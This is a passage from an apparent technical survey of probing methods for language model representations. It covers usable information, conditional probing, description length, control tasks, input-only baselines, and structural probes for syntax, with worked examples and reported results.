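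But the argument also undermines the gain as a measure of the model. With perfect probes, G would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds once the word is known. That is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model that keeps its inputs distinguishable. In the experiments, however, the estimated gain for Basque and Finnish was −0.06 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. The estimate was negative because the tags were easier to learn from fastText than from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this implication of the argument and recommend that researchers develop a rigorous measure of ease of extraction.

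### Usable information

One such measure appeared in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, began with an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. For any real reader the decrypted text is far more useful. They therefore measured information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

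H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label y given x, and ∅ means no input. I_V is called V-information or usable information. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with fixed Gaussian errors, I_V equals R-squared multiplied by the variance of the predicted quantity.

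Computation can increase usable information, as a small example shows. Let a and b be two independent coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair (a, b) determines the label, so the pair and the label have 1 bit of mutual information. But no weighted sum of a and b helps predict the label, so the usable information for a linear probe is 0 bits. If a layer adds a third entry that is 1 when a and b differ, the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

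Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between existing and usable information for representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form.

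In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They point out that a scheme giving every sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with the tags as BERT does. They take this as a reason not to use probes to estimate mutual information, but they do not conclude that probing is meaningless. On their account, choosing V amounts to stating a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. A linear probe tests whether the property is linearly encoded, so its score should not be read as a poor estimate of mutual information.

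This reply seems right to me as a defence of probing, but it has a cost.

V-information assumes the researcher has found the best predictor in V, so it does not measure how many labelled examples the probe needed to reach that predictor. A probe that memorises thousands of words can therefore score as well as one that learns a simple rule.

### Conditional probing

Researchers usually compare hidden states with a simpler baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score. This can mislead when the two contain different parts of the answer. Suppose word identity alone gives the right tag for 90 percent of words, and some layer encodes only the tags of the other 10 percent. A probe on that layer might score 30 percent, so the subtraction gives −60 points, even though the layer encodes exactly the tags that the baseline lacks.

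Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes:

score on [B; h] − score on [B; 0]

The first probe takes the baseline B and the hidden state h as input, and the second takes B with zeros in place of h. Subtracting the second probe's score from the first's gives 100 − 90 = 10 points in the example. If the score is the negative of the loss in bits, this difference estimates the usable information that h adds to B.

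Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to the ELMo question, with the word vectors as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first context layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still scored higher, but the gap halved, so the suspicion about word recognition was partly correct. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT from 2019, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of the information that faded was already available in the word vectors, and the part that depended on context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

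### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort that V-information leaves out. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe, Alice could use short codes for labels to which the probe gives high probability. An efficient code uses −log₂ p(y|x) bits for a label with probability p(y|x), so a label with probability ½ takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe, and sending him its weights would take many bits.

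The *online code* avoids sending them. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the design of the probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any compression, at log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. With blocks ending at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and θᵢ for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

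L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), with i running from 1 to S − 1

and the compression is n log₂K / L.

With 1,000 binary labels in equal numbers, sending everything uncoded costs 1,000 bits. A probe that learns quickly might produce these costs:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 |
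| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.45 | 90 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.25 | 150 |

The total is 400 bits, a compression of 2.5. Another probe might need several hundred examples before it predicts well, and use 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 bits per label in the last three blocks. Its code would take 680 bits, a compression of about 1.5, even if both probes had the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels. Code length therefore summarises the whole learning curve, not just the final accuracy.

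Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3 percent) than on the real tags (93.7 percent). But the code length was 302,000 bits for the control labels and 173,000 for the real tags, so the real tags were much easier to learn. On the first context layer, the code length was 515,000 bits for the control labels and 96,000 for the real tags. They also tried ten sizes and designs of probe on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the control labels than on the real tags, but the control labels never had the shorter code.

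Encoding the real tags took 96,000 bits using the first of ELMo's two context layers and 115,000 using the second. This ranking was stable across five random seeds, but the ranking by accuracy changed with the seed. Description length therefore agrees with conditional probing in favouring the first layer, but selectivity does not.

A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values do not matter. It also removes unnecessary units. On the first context layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels. The two codes gave similar results, but the online code is easier to adopt because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

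Description length still depends on the kind of probe and on the dataset. The first blocks always take many bits to encode, and a larger dataset spreads those bits over more labels, so compression figures from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### Untrained models

Another check is to keep the real labels but replace the language model with one that has random weights. If a probe does as well on the untrained model, pretraining did not produce the result. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes on untrained LSTMs did surprisingly well. When trained on all the labelled data, a probe on the first layer of their best language model tagged 96.7 percent of words correctly, compared with 93.8 percent for a probe on an untrained network and 89.9 percent for giving each word its most frequent tag.

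With 1 percent of the labelled data, the trained model still reached 94.8 percent, while the untrained one fell to 74.5 percent, below the 81.8 percent of the most-frequent-tag rule. Zhang and Bowman argue that a random network scrambles the words around each position without erasing them, so a probe with enough examples can identify the neighbouring words and memorise which combinations go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The untrained networks did better than every trained one, so training had made the exact words harder to recover from the hidden states, even though it made grammar easier to predict.

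A comparison with an untrained baseline should include a learning curve or a code length as well as accuracy. Voita and Titov found that replacing ELMo's trained context layers with random ones lowered tagging accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but lengthened the online code by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so comparing the trained model with their baseline isolates what training added to the processing of context. Randomising the word vectors as well makes the baseline much weaker, and the trained model may then beat it by a wide margin mostly because its word vectors are good.

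### When two controls disagree

The untrained baseline and selectivity can rank the same probes in opposite orders. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 Small with a method that has no separate classifier. This method puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the input, and the frozen model produces the label as its next token. The table gives accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, in percent. In the last column, all of GPT-2's weights are random. Always giving the most common tag would score 12.58.

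| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three on selectivity, since it learned random tags for most words, but best against the untrained baseline, because it learned almost nothing from a network with random weights.

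To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random GPT-2 as well. Control accuracy fell from 74.48 percent to 7.66 percent with prompting, and from 69.58 percent to 45.71 percent with the small network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the language model as well as the probe, so selectivity does not purely measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Pretraining cannot teach a model the random tags, but it can make words easier to recognise, which is most of what the control task requires.

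The untrained baseline does not isolate what the probe itself has learned either. The trainable vectors work by steering the model's computation, and a random network offers little to steer. Their failure on a random network therefore does not show that they would learn nothing of their own in a trained model, and the 74.48 percent result suggests that they can learn a great deal. The two controls are most informative for ordinary probes, and a result that passes only one of them needs an explanation.

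### Controls for other kinds of label

A control that gives words random tags suits tasks in which each word has a label. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built such a control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. For every language except Igbo, selectivity was positive in every layer of all seven models they probed. They could not extend the control to news topics, where the label belongs to a whole text, and it was unclear how to extend it to names that span several words. They used untrained models as the control for these two tasks.

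A more general solution is to identify a feature the probe could exploit and randomise the labels with respect to it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) does this for positions in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers copied each hidden state from the chain into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. Across 25 reasoning tasks, linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

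States from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might only be detecting how far along the chain a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes to check:

- In the *origin control*, all states at the same position get one random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. These probes averaged 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen.
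- In the *within-position control*, the real labels are shuffled among the states at each position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the link to particular states is gone. These probes averaged 0.552 and 0.532.

The real probes beat the within-position control on every task in both models, by 0.284 on average for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position explains little of their success. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the real probe was close to chance at 0.524. The controls don't rule out the possibility that the probes detect which questions are easy. Shuffling labels across questions also removes differences in difficulty between them, so a probe that detected easy questions would beat both controls without detecting anything specific to a single state.

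### Which control answers which doubt

| Doubt about a high score | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised individual examples | Accuracy on unseen examples | Memorisation of words that occur in both sets |
| The probe memorised a label for each word | Control task and selectivity | Whether a difference between layers comes from grammar or from how easily words can be recognised |
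| The result does not depend on pretraining | The same probe on an untrained model | How much the probe learned by itself |
| The hidden states add nothing to the word vectors | Conditional probing | How many examples the probe needed |
| The probe needed a lot of data or capacity | Description length | Comparisons between datasets of different sizes |
| The probe detects position | Labels randomised by position | Other shortcuts, such as the difficulty of the question |

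When each word has a label, a linear probe with a control task and an untrained baseline addresses the most common doubts with little extra work. The online code is worth adding when two layers' accuracies are too close to tell the layers apart. A probe can pass all of these checks and still rely on a cue in the text, such as its length, and only an input-only baseline would reveal this.

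## Checking whether the text alone gives the answer

In base 8, a number's last digit determines its remainders on division by 2, 4 and 8. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), linear probes predicted these remainders perfectly from the hidden states of a model trained on arithmetic, but probes on the raw digits and on an untrained network were also perfect. Probes with random labels scored at chance, so memorisation does not explain the trained model's result. The trained model had an advantage only for targets that combine several digits.

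To check whether the text alone gives the answer, researchers train an input-only baseline, which sees the text but not the hidden states. They train it on the same examples and measure how much the hidden states improve prediction.

The baseline that predicts the label from the text alone has to be simple, because the text always contains at least as much information as the hidden states. If word counts predict the label as well as a probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything interesting. If only a second language model can match the probe, the property is at least not obvious from the surface of the text.

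### When the label coincides with the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B that called for three types of reasoning. The deductive questions all came from a logic benchmark, the inductive ones from a science benchmark, and the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from a third benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but it might only have been identifying which benchmark each question came from.

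The abductive questions had two answer options and the other two types had four. A predictor given only the number of options could identify every abductive question and guess between the other two types, getting 67 percent right. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3 percent for their version of this predictor, which is hard to reconcile with this design. The probe remained almost perfect on the two datasets with four options, so it must have had other cues as well.

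Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and response length, and subtracted the prediction. Probes on what was left scored about 33.5 percent, which is chance. The researchers conclude that format explains the whole separation.

This last step cannot show whether the model represents reasoning type or only the dataset. The two are the same label here, so the regression removes both. It leaves all three types with nearly the same average hidden state, and when the class averages are equal, the best logistic regression has weights of zero. The probe would therefore have fallen to chance whatever the hidden states contained. Separating the two would require several types of reasoning within one dataset, or one type from several datasets.

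Subtracting a feature is safer when the feature varies within each class. For the probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests, Di Cicco used only the training data to fit a line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, then subtracted the fitted values. This removes the linear effect of length without removing the label. Prompt format is also a concern for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test.

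### Building an input-only baseline

The simplest baseline is a lookup table. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning. They counted the test items that also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. These made up 97 percent of the test items in a standard part-of-speech dataset but only 3 percent in a dataset about relations between nouns.

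They then removed these items from the test sets. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for probes on untrained networks than for probes on trained ones. When the task was to group words into phrases, for example, a linear probe lost 12 percent of its accuracy on BERT and 25 percent on a BERT with random weights. Easy test items may therefore explain much of why untrained networks scored surprisingly well in earlier studies.

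A flexible probe could also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes small neural networks that predicted the correct result of a calculation from hidden states, even when the model answered wrongly. These probes might have extracted the two numbers and done the arithmetic. This is less likely because the numbers were already decodable at layer 5, while the result became decodable only in deeper layers. Still, the early layers might store the numbers in a form that is easy to read but hard to calculate with.

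For whole texts, the usual baseline is a *bag-of-words* classifier, a logistic regression on the words in the text that ignores their order. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four baselines on the same data splits. The first was a bag of words, the second used measurements such as the question's length, the third added the question's subject area, and the fourth added how hard Kazei expected it to be. The main measure was the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

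The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training cutoff. Without the obscure facts, the questions the models answered correctly would have been nearly the same as those about the time before the cutoff, and a probe could have predicted correctness by detecting a recent year. Kazei probed the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and classified each answer as correct, a refusal or a confabulation (a confident wrong answer).

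For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added little to the prediction of correctness. They improved it by 2.4 points on all questions and 3.0 on those about the past, but worsened it by 2.5 on the obscure ones. The probe could choose among 29 layers and the baseline among only four sets of features, so a margin of a point or two might appear even with no signal. For telling refusals from confabulations, the hidden states added 7.4 points. All 147 refusals concerned recent events, but the margin was 9.6 points even among questions about recent events, so the probe used more than the year.

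Kazei suggests that refusal and correctness are different kinds of property. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must encode that outcome, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded to that opening. The probe therefore probably detects the words the model is about to write rather than a general signal that it lacks the answer.

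The results varied widely between models. The margin for refusal was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, within the noise. On two public sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's later training that taught it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. The near-zero margins for correctness come from one small model on one set of questions, and do not extend to small models in general.

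### Minimal pairs and matched examples

A baseline can only rule out the cues that someone thought to include. A minimal pair removes most cues at once, because its two examples differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are here" is grammatical and "The keys to the cabinet is here" is not, but they differ by only one word, so a probe can't use length or topic to tell them apart.

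One pair is not enough, because "are" could become a marker of good sentences. Adding "The key to the cabinet is here" and its ungrammatical counterpart with "are" fixes this. A linear bag-of-words classifier gives each word a score s and adds up the scores, and over the two grammatical sentences the words that vary contribute

s(keys) + s(are) + s(key) + s(is)

which is also their contribution over the two ungrammatical ones. The classifier therefore cannot score both grammatical sentences above both ungrammatical ones. Researchers have built large safety datasets from minimal pairs for the same reason.

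Some properties do not allow such small edits, but the examples can still be matched on anything that might give the answer away. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Predictions based on the probability the model gave to its own tokens had an AUROC of only 0.515.

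The probe might only have detected how hard each puzzle was. On 1,164 further puzzles, token probability and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to these raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to count as a gain. Kirin then held difficulty constant by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time, so difficulty does not fully explain its predictions. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the signal is also in the visible reasoning.

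Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems in four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They called a problem sensitive if changing the detail lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They kept all versions of a problem on the same side of each train-test split. A probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760, and a classifier on the prompt's words reached 0.651. A third classifier, which used only how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues consider this classifier on par with the probe, and it needs no access to hidden states.

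A probe with fixed weights, tested on 15 new problems, had an AUROC of 0.820 overall but only 0.667 to 0.688 among problems with the same kind of irrelevant detail. Some kinds of detail cause trouble far more often than others, so part of the overall score came from recognising the kind of detail. Scoring a probe separately within each group is an easy way to check for this.

### Misleading queries

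Another approach is to write test examples whose wording suggests the wrong label. Choo and colleagues did this for their three yes-or-no questions about user requests (outside information, reasoning, changes to the world). To keep topic from predicting the label, half of the training requests came in groups of eight about the same scenario, one for each combination of answers. On the main test, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right for 94.02 percent of requests, compared with 83.26 percent for a bag-of-words baseline. Adding short strings of letters to the baseline raised its score to 85.98 percent, so wording alone was enough to get all three answers right for most requests.

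The misleading test had 220 requests. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, and gives the number in the same request. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but no lookup is needed. The results, in percent, were:

| Predictor | Outside information | Reasoning | Changes the world | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 61.04 | 44.29 | 79.45 | 38.64 |
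| Sentence embeddings | 55.84 | 55.71 | 75.34 | 37.27 |
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.73 | 67.14 | 97.26 | 60.45 |

(The first three columns cover only the requests designed to mislead on that question.)

The probes' lead over the bag of words doubled, from 11 points to 22, so they were using information beyond individual words. But their accuracy fell by 34 points, so the wording misled them too. The fall was smallest for the question about changes to the world, perhaps because its labelling rule depends on explicit verbs such as "book". Probes on three other models from different families scored between 58 and 62 percent. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, so the set covers only the kinds of misleading wording those models produced.

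### Texts from another source

A probe can also learn features that are specific to one collection of texts, and testing on a random split of that collection will not reveal this. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict how well people write in a foreign language. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, which teachers or examiners had mostly rated on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They probed seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, each of which turns a text into a single vector.

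They measured agreement with the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts with true level i and predicted level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share to expect if predictions and true levels were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and unrelated predictions give 0. Because the errors are squared, missing by two levels costs four times as much as missing by one. The baseline used only the length of the text and the average lengths of its sentences and words.

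| Test texts | Probes, mean κ | Baseline, κ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same nine collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

Much of the probes' advantage disappeared on a new collection, perhaps partly because the collections differ greatly in level. For example, only 2 of the 806 Italian texts are above B1, so recognising Italian almost rules out the upper levels. The baseline had no information about language or collection, which may explain part of the probes' 0.141 advantage. A stricter baseline would have included both.

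The fall in kappa from 0.587 to 0.379 probably overstates the failure, because kappa tends to be lower when the texts span few levels, as they do within one collection. The baseline also fell. A new collection changes the language, the topics and the raters at once, so the experiment does not show which of these the probes depended on.

A size trend measured on familiar data may not hold on other collections. At each probe's best layer, kappa on the original collections rose from 0.684 to 0.705 and 0.712 for Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On withheld collections, the scores were 0.427, 0.452 and 0.453, and the best average, 0.481, came from a different model with only 0.6 billion parameters. When scores were averaged over all layers, the smallest Qwen3 model did best on withheld collections.

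### Letters in a word: a study of 16 models

Language models process tokens instead of letters, yet probes can often recover a word's spelling from their hidden states. Suppose a probe on the final token of the prompt *The last letter of the word "cat" is* predicts "t". The model may have stored the letter with the word, or produced it in response to the prompt. *Character Information in Language Models* (November 2026) compares probes of the same design at two positions to distinguish these possibilities.

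The researchers probed hidden states at two positions. The first is the word itself in a neutral sentence: *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* Because the models read from left to right, the hidden states at that position reflect only the word and the two words before it. The second is the *answer position*, the last token of the prompt, which they probed both with the question and with the neutral sentence.

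The experiments covered 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Nine of the eleven tasks covered a word's first, last and most frequent letter, the letter at a given position, the letter before a given one, whether a given letter occurs, the word's length, its number of different letters, and how often a given letter occurs. The other two were redesigned versions of the tasks on the number of different letters and how often a given letter occurs. Every task used about 800 examples built from common English words of three to nine letters, and no word appeared in both the training and test data.

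The input-only baseline was a *word-only floor*, the best accuracy among simple predictors given only the word's length, its set of letters in no particular order, and any letter the question mentions. For predicting the last letter, the floor is 55.2 percent, while always guessing the most common last letter is right only 14.5 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy above the floor in percentage points, averaged over the 16 models, for prompts without worked examples.

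| Property | At the word | Answer position, no question | Answer position, with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

All three letter properties were decodable at the word in every model. For the last letter, 73 percent of the signal was already in the looked-up token vectors. Word length was barely decodable at the word but became decodable at the answer position when the prompt asked for it.

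The information stored with the word did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of size was −0.16 for the first letter, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066). Sixteen models are too few to rule out some growth for the last letter.

What did grow was the signal added by asking the question, meaning accuracy at the answer position with the question minus accuracy there with the neutral sentence. This table gives the change in that difference, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in model size:

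| Property | All layers | Second half of the network | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +12.6 | +16.2 | −1.4 |
| Most frequent letter | +19.2 | +20.2 | −0.3 |
| Letter at a given position | +14.0 | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Letter before a given one | +9.4 | +9.1 | +0.4 |

The growth occurred only in late layers, and it was about as large within model families as across them. The question ends right next to the word, while the neutral sentence ends several tokens later. This difference might have favoured the question, but it cannot produce a trend with size because it is the same for every model. The last row is the weakest evidence, because only 3 of the 16 models exceeded the floor on that task without worked examples.

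In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less decodable at the answer position than at the word (25.7 points above the floor versus 30.7). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was more decodable at the answer position (43.4 versus 34.4). About 70 percent of the question's effect on the last letter's decodability depended on asking for that letter. Asking about another property of the word's spelling contributed 8 percent, and the rest came from a prompt that led up to an answer without specifying what was being asked for.

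Several plausible claims failed the controls. For example, when the researchers removed the question from a prompt with three worked examples, half of the signal for the last letter seemed to remain when measured against guessing the most common answer, but none remained when measured against the word-only floor. The apparent signal was information about length and letters that any predictor with access to the word would have.

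The counting tasks show how hard it is to remove such shortcuts. At first, only 2 of the 16 models beat the floor at counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The researchers had balanced the answers, but a word must be fairly long to contain a letter three times, so length alone predicted the count. After they made length independent of the answer, the floor was still 61 percent, because about half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about the letter "e", and a word without repeated letters can only give the answer "one". They then used only words with exactly two repeated letters and balanced which letters the questions asked about. The floor fell to 40 percent, and 14 models exceeded it. On this version of the task, the effect of asking the question did not grow significantly with model size.

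The controls also weaken the evidence that larger models can report more of what their hidden states encode. For the last letter, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own answers shrank from 42 points in the smallest models to 1 point in the largest. But the probes on the largest models were almost perfect, and percentage points compress differences near 100 percent. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which do not compress them, the trend was not significant (p = 0.24). Putting the question before the word made the last letter more decodable at the word in all 16 models, but this does not show that the models were preparing to answer, because changing "The word" to "In the word" had a similar effect without any question.

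The researchers do not explain why probes at the answer position overtake probes at the word in larger models. The late layers might compute the property, combine information from a word's several tokens, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. The researchers also ran no random-label control. They kept training words out of the test data, but the two sets could still share tokens, so a probe could have learned that a token such as "ing" ends in "g" without detecting spelling in general. Splitting the data by token would test this for the information stored with the word, but testing whether the models use the late-layer signal would require changing their hidden states.

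## What probes have found about grammar

Much of grammar consists of relations between words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the verb "was" belongs with "chef", although "store" is right next to it. Linguists draw such relations as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its *head*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* points out that "chef" is one link from "was" in this sentence, while "store" is four links away. Testing whether a model's hidden states encode the tree therefore requires a probe that works on pairs of words.

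### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a specific hypothesis, namely that some linear transformation of the hidden states turns tree distance into geometric distance. Their probe is a matrix B with

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words and d(i, j) is their distance in the tree. To find B, they minimised

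Σₛ (1/nₛ²) Σᵢⱼ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

over newspaper sentences with known trees, where nₛ is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by nₛ² stops long sentences from dominating. For a new sentence, they computed all the distances and took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The main score is the percentage of true links in this tree.

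For example, suppose a model of width 3 has these hidden states for "She drinks tea":

| Word | Hidden state h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| drinks | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| tea | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) |

The third entry might mark nouns and pronouns. It puts "she" and "tea" each at a squared distance of 10 from "drinks", but only 2 from each other. A minimum spanning tree on the raw hidden states would therefore wrongly link "she" to "tea". B keeps the first two entries and drops the third, so both words are at a squared distance of 1 from "drinks" and 2 from each other, as in the parse tree.

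Squaring the distances allows any tree of n words to fit exactly into n − 1 dimensions. If every link has its own perpendicular direction, the squared lengths along a path add up by Pythagoras' theorem. Plain distances could not fit a tree in which a word has three neighbours, because that word would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

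Their results from 2019 were:

| Source of the tree | True links found, percent |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors with a random context layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

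The most informative comparison is between ELMo and the random layer on top of its word vectors. ELMo scored 17 points higher, and that gap must come from training the context layer. The table has no untrained BERT, so it doesn't support an equally direct claim about BERT. Giving B more than 64 or 128 output dimensions did not improve the score, although the models' hidden states had 768 or 1,024. A second probe predicted a word's depth in the tree from ‖Bh‖². On BERT-large, it found the root of the sentence 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for the best baseline.

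A small probe can extract more than these scores show. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a parser with as many weights as the structural probe found 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, although the structural probe ranked the distances between words better. Hewitt and Manning had expected other probes to parse more accurately, and defended theirs as a test of one strict claim about geometry. The structural probe also doesn't recover a link's direction or its type, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) added angles to the probe to predict both. The original version is still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, keeps the same formula and 64 dimensions.

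### Which links the probe recovers

An average of 80 percent could hide large differences between kinds of sentence. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on artificial sentences. Three words between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered the probes' accuracy on that link by about 40 points. A different noun next to the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", also caused errors. For the most deeply nested links in ordinary text, the structural probe did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words had little effect on the probes' accuracy.

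The probes therefore favour nearby words, but they still found far more links overall than the rule of joining neighbours did. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how much distance explains by scoring each of 42 grammatical relations separately. The probe did best on fixed phrases and on auxiliaries in passives, and worst on adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency does not explain the difference, because passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses are about equally common in their data.

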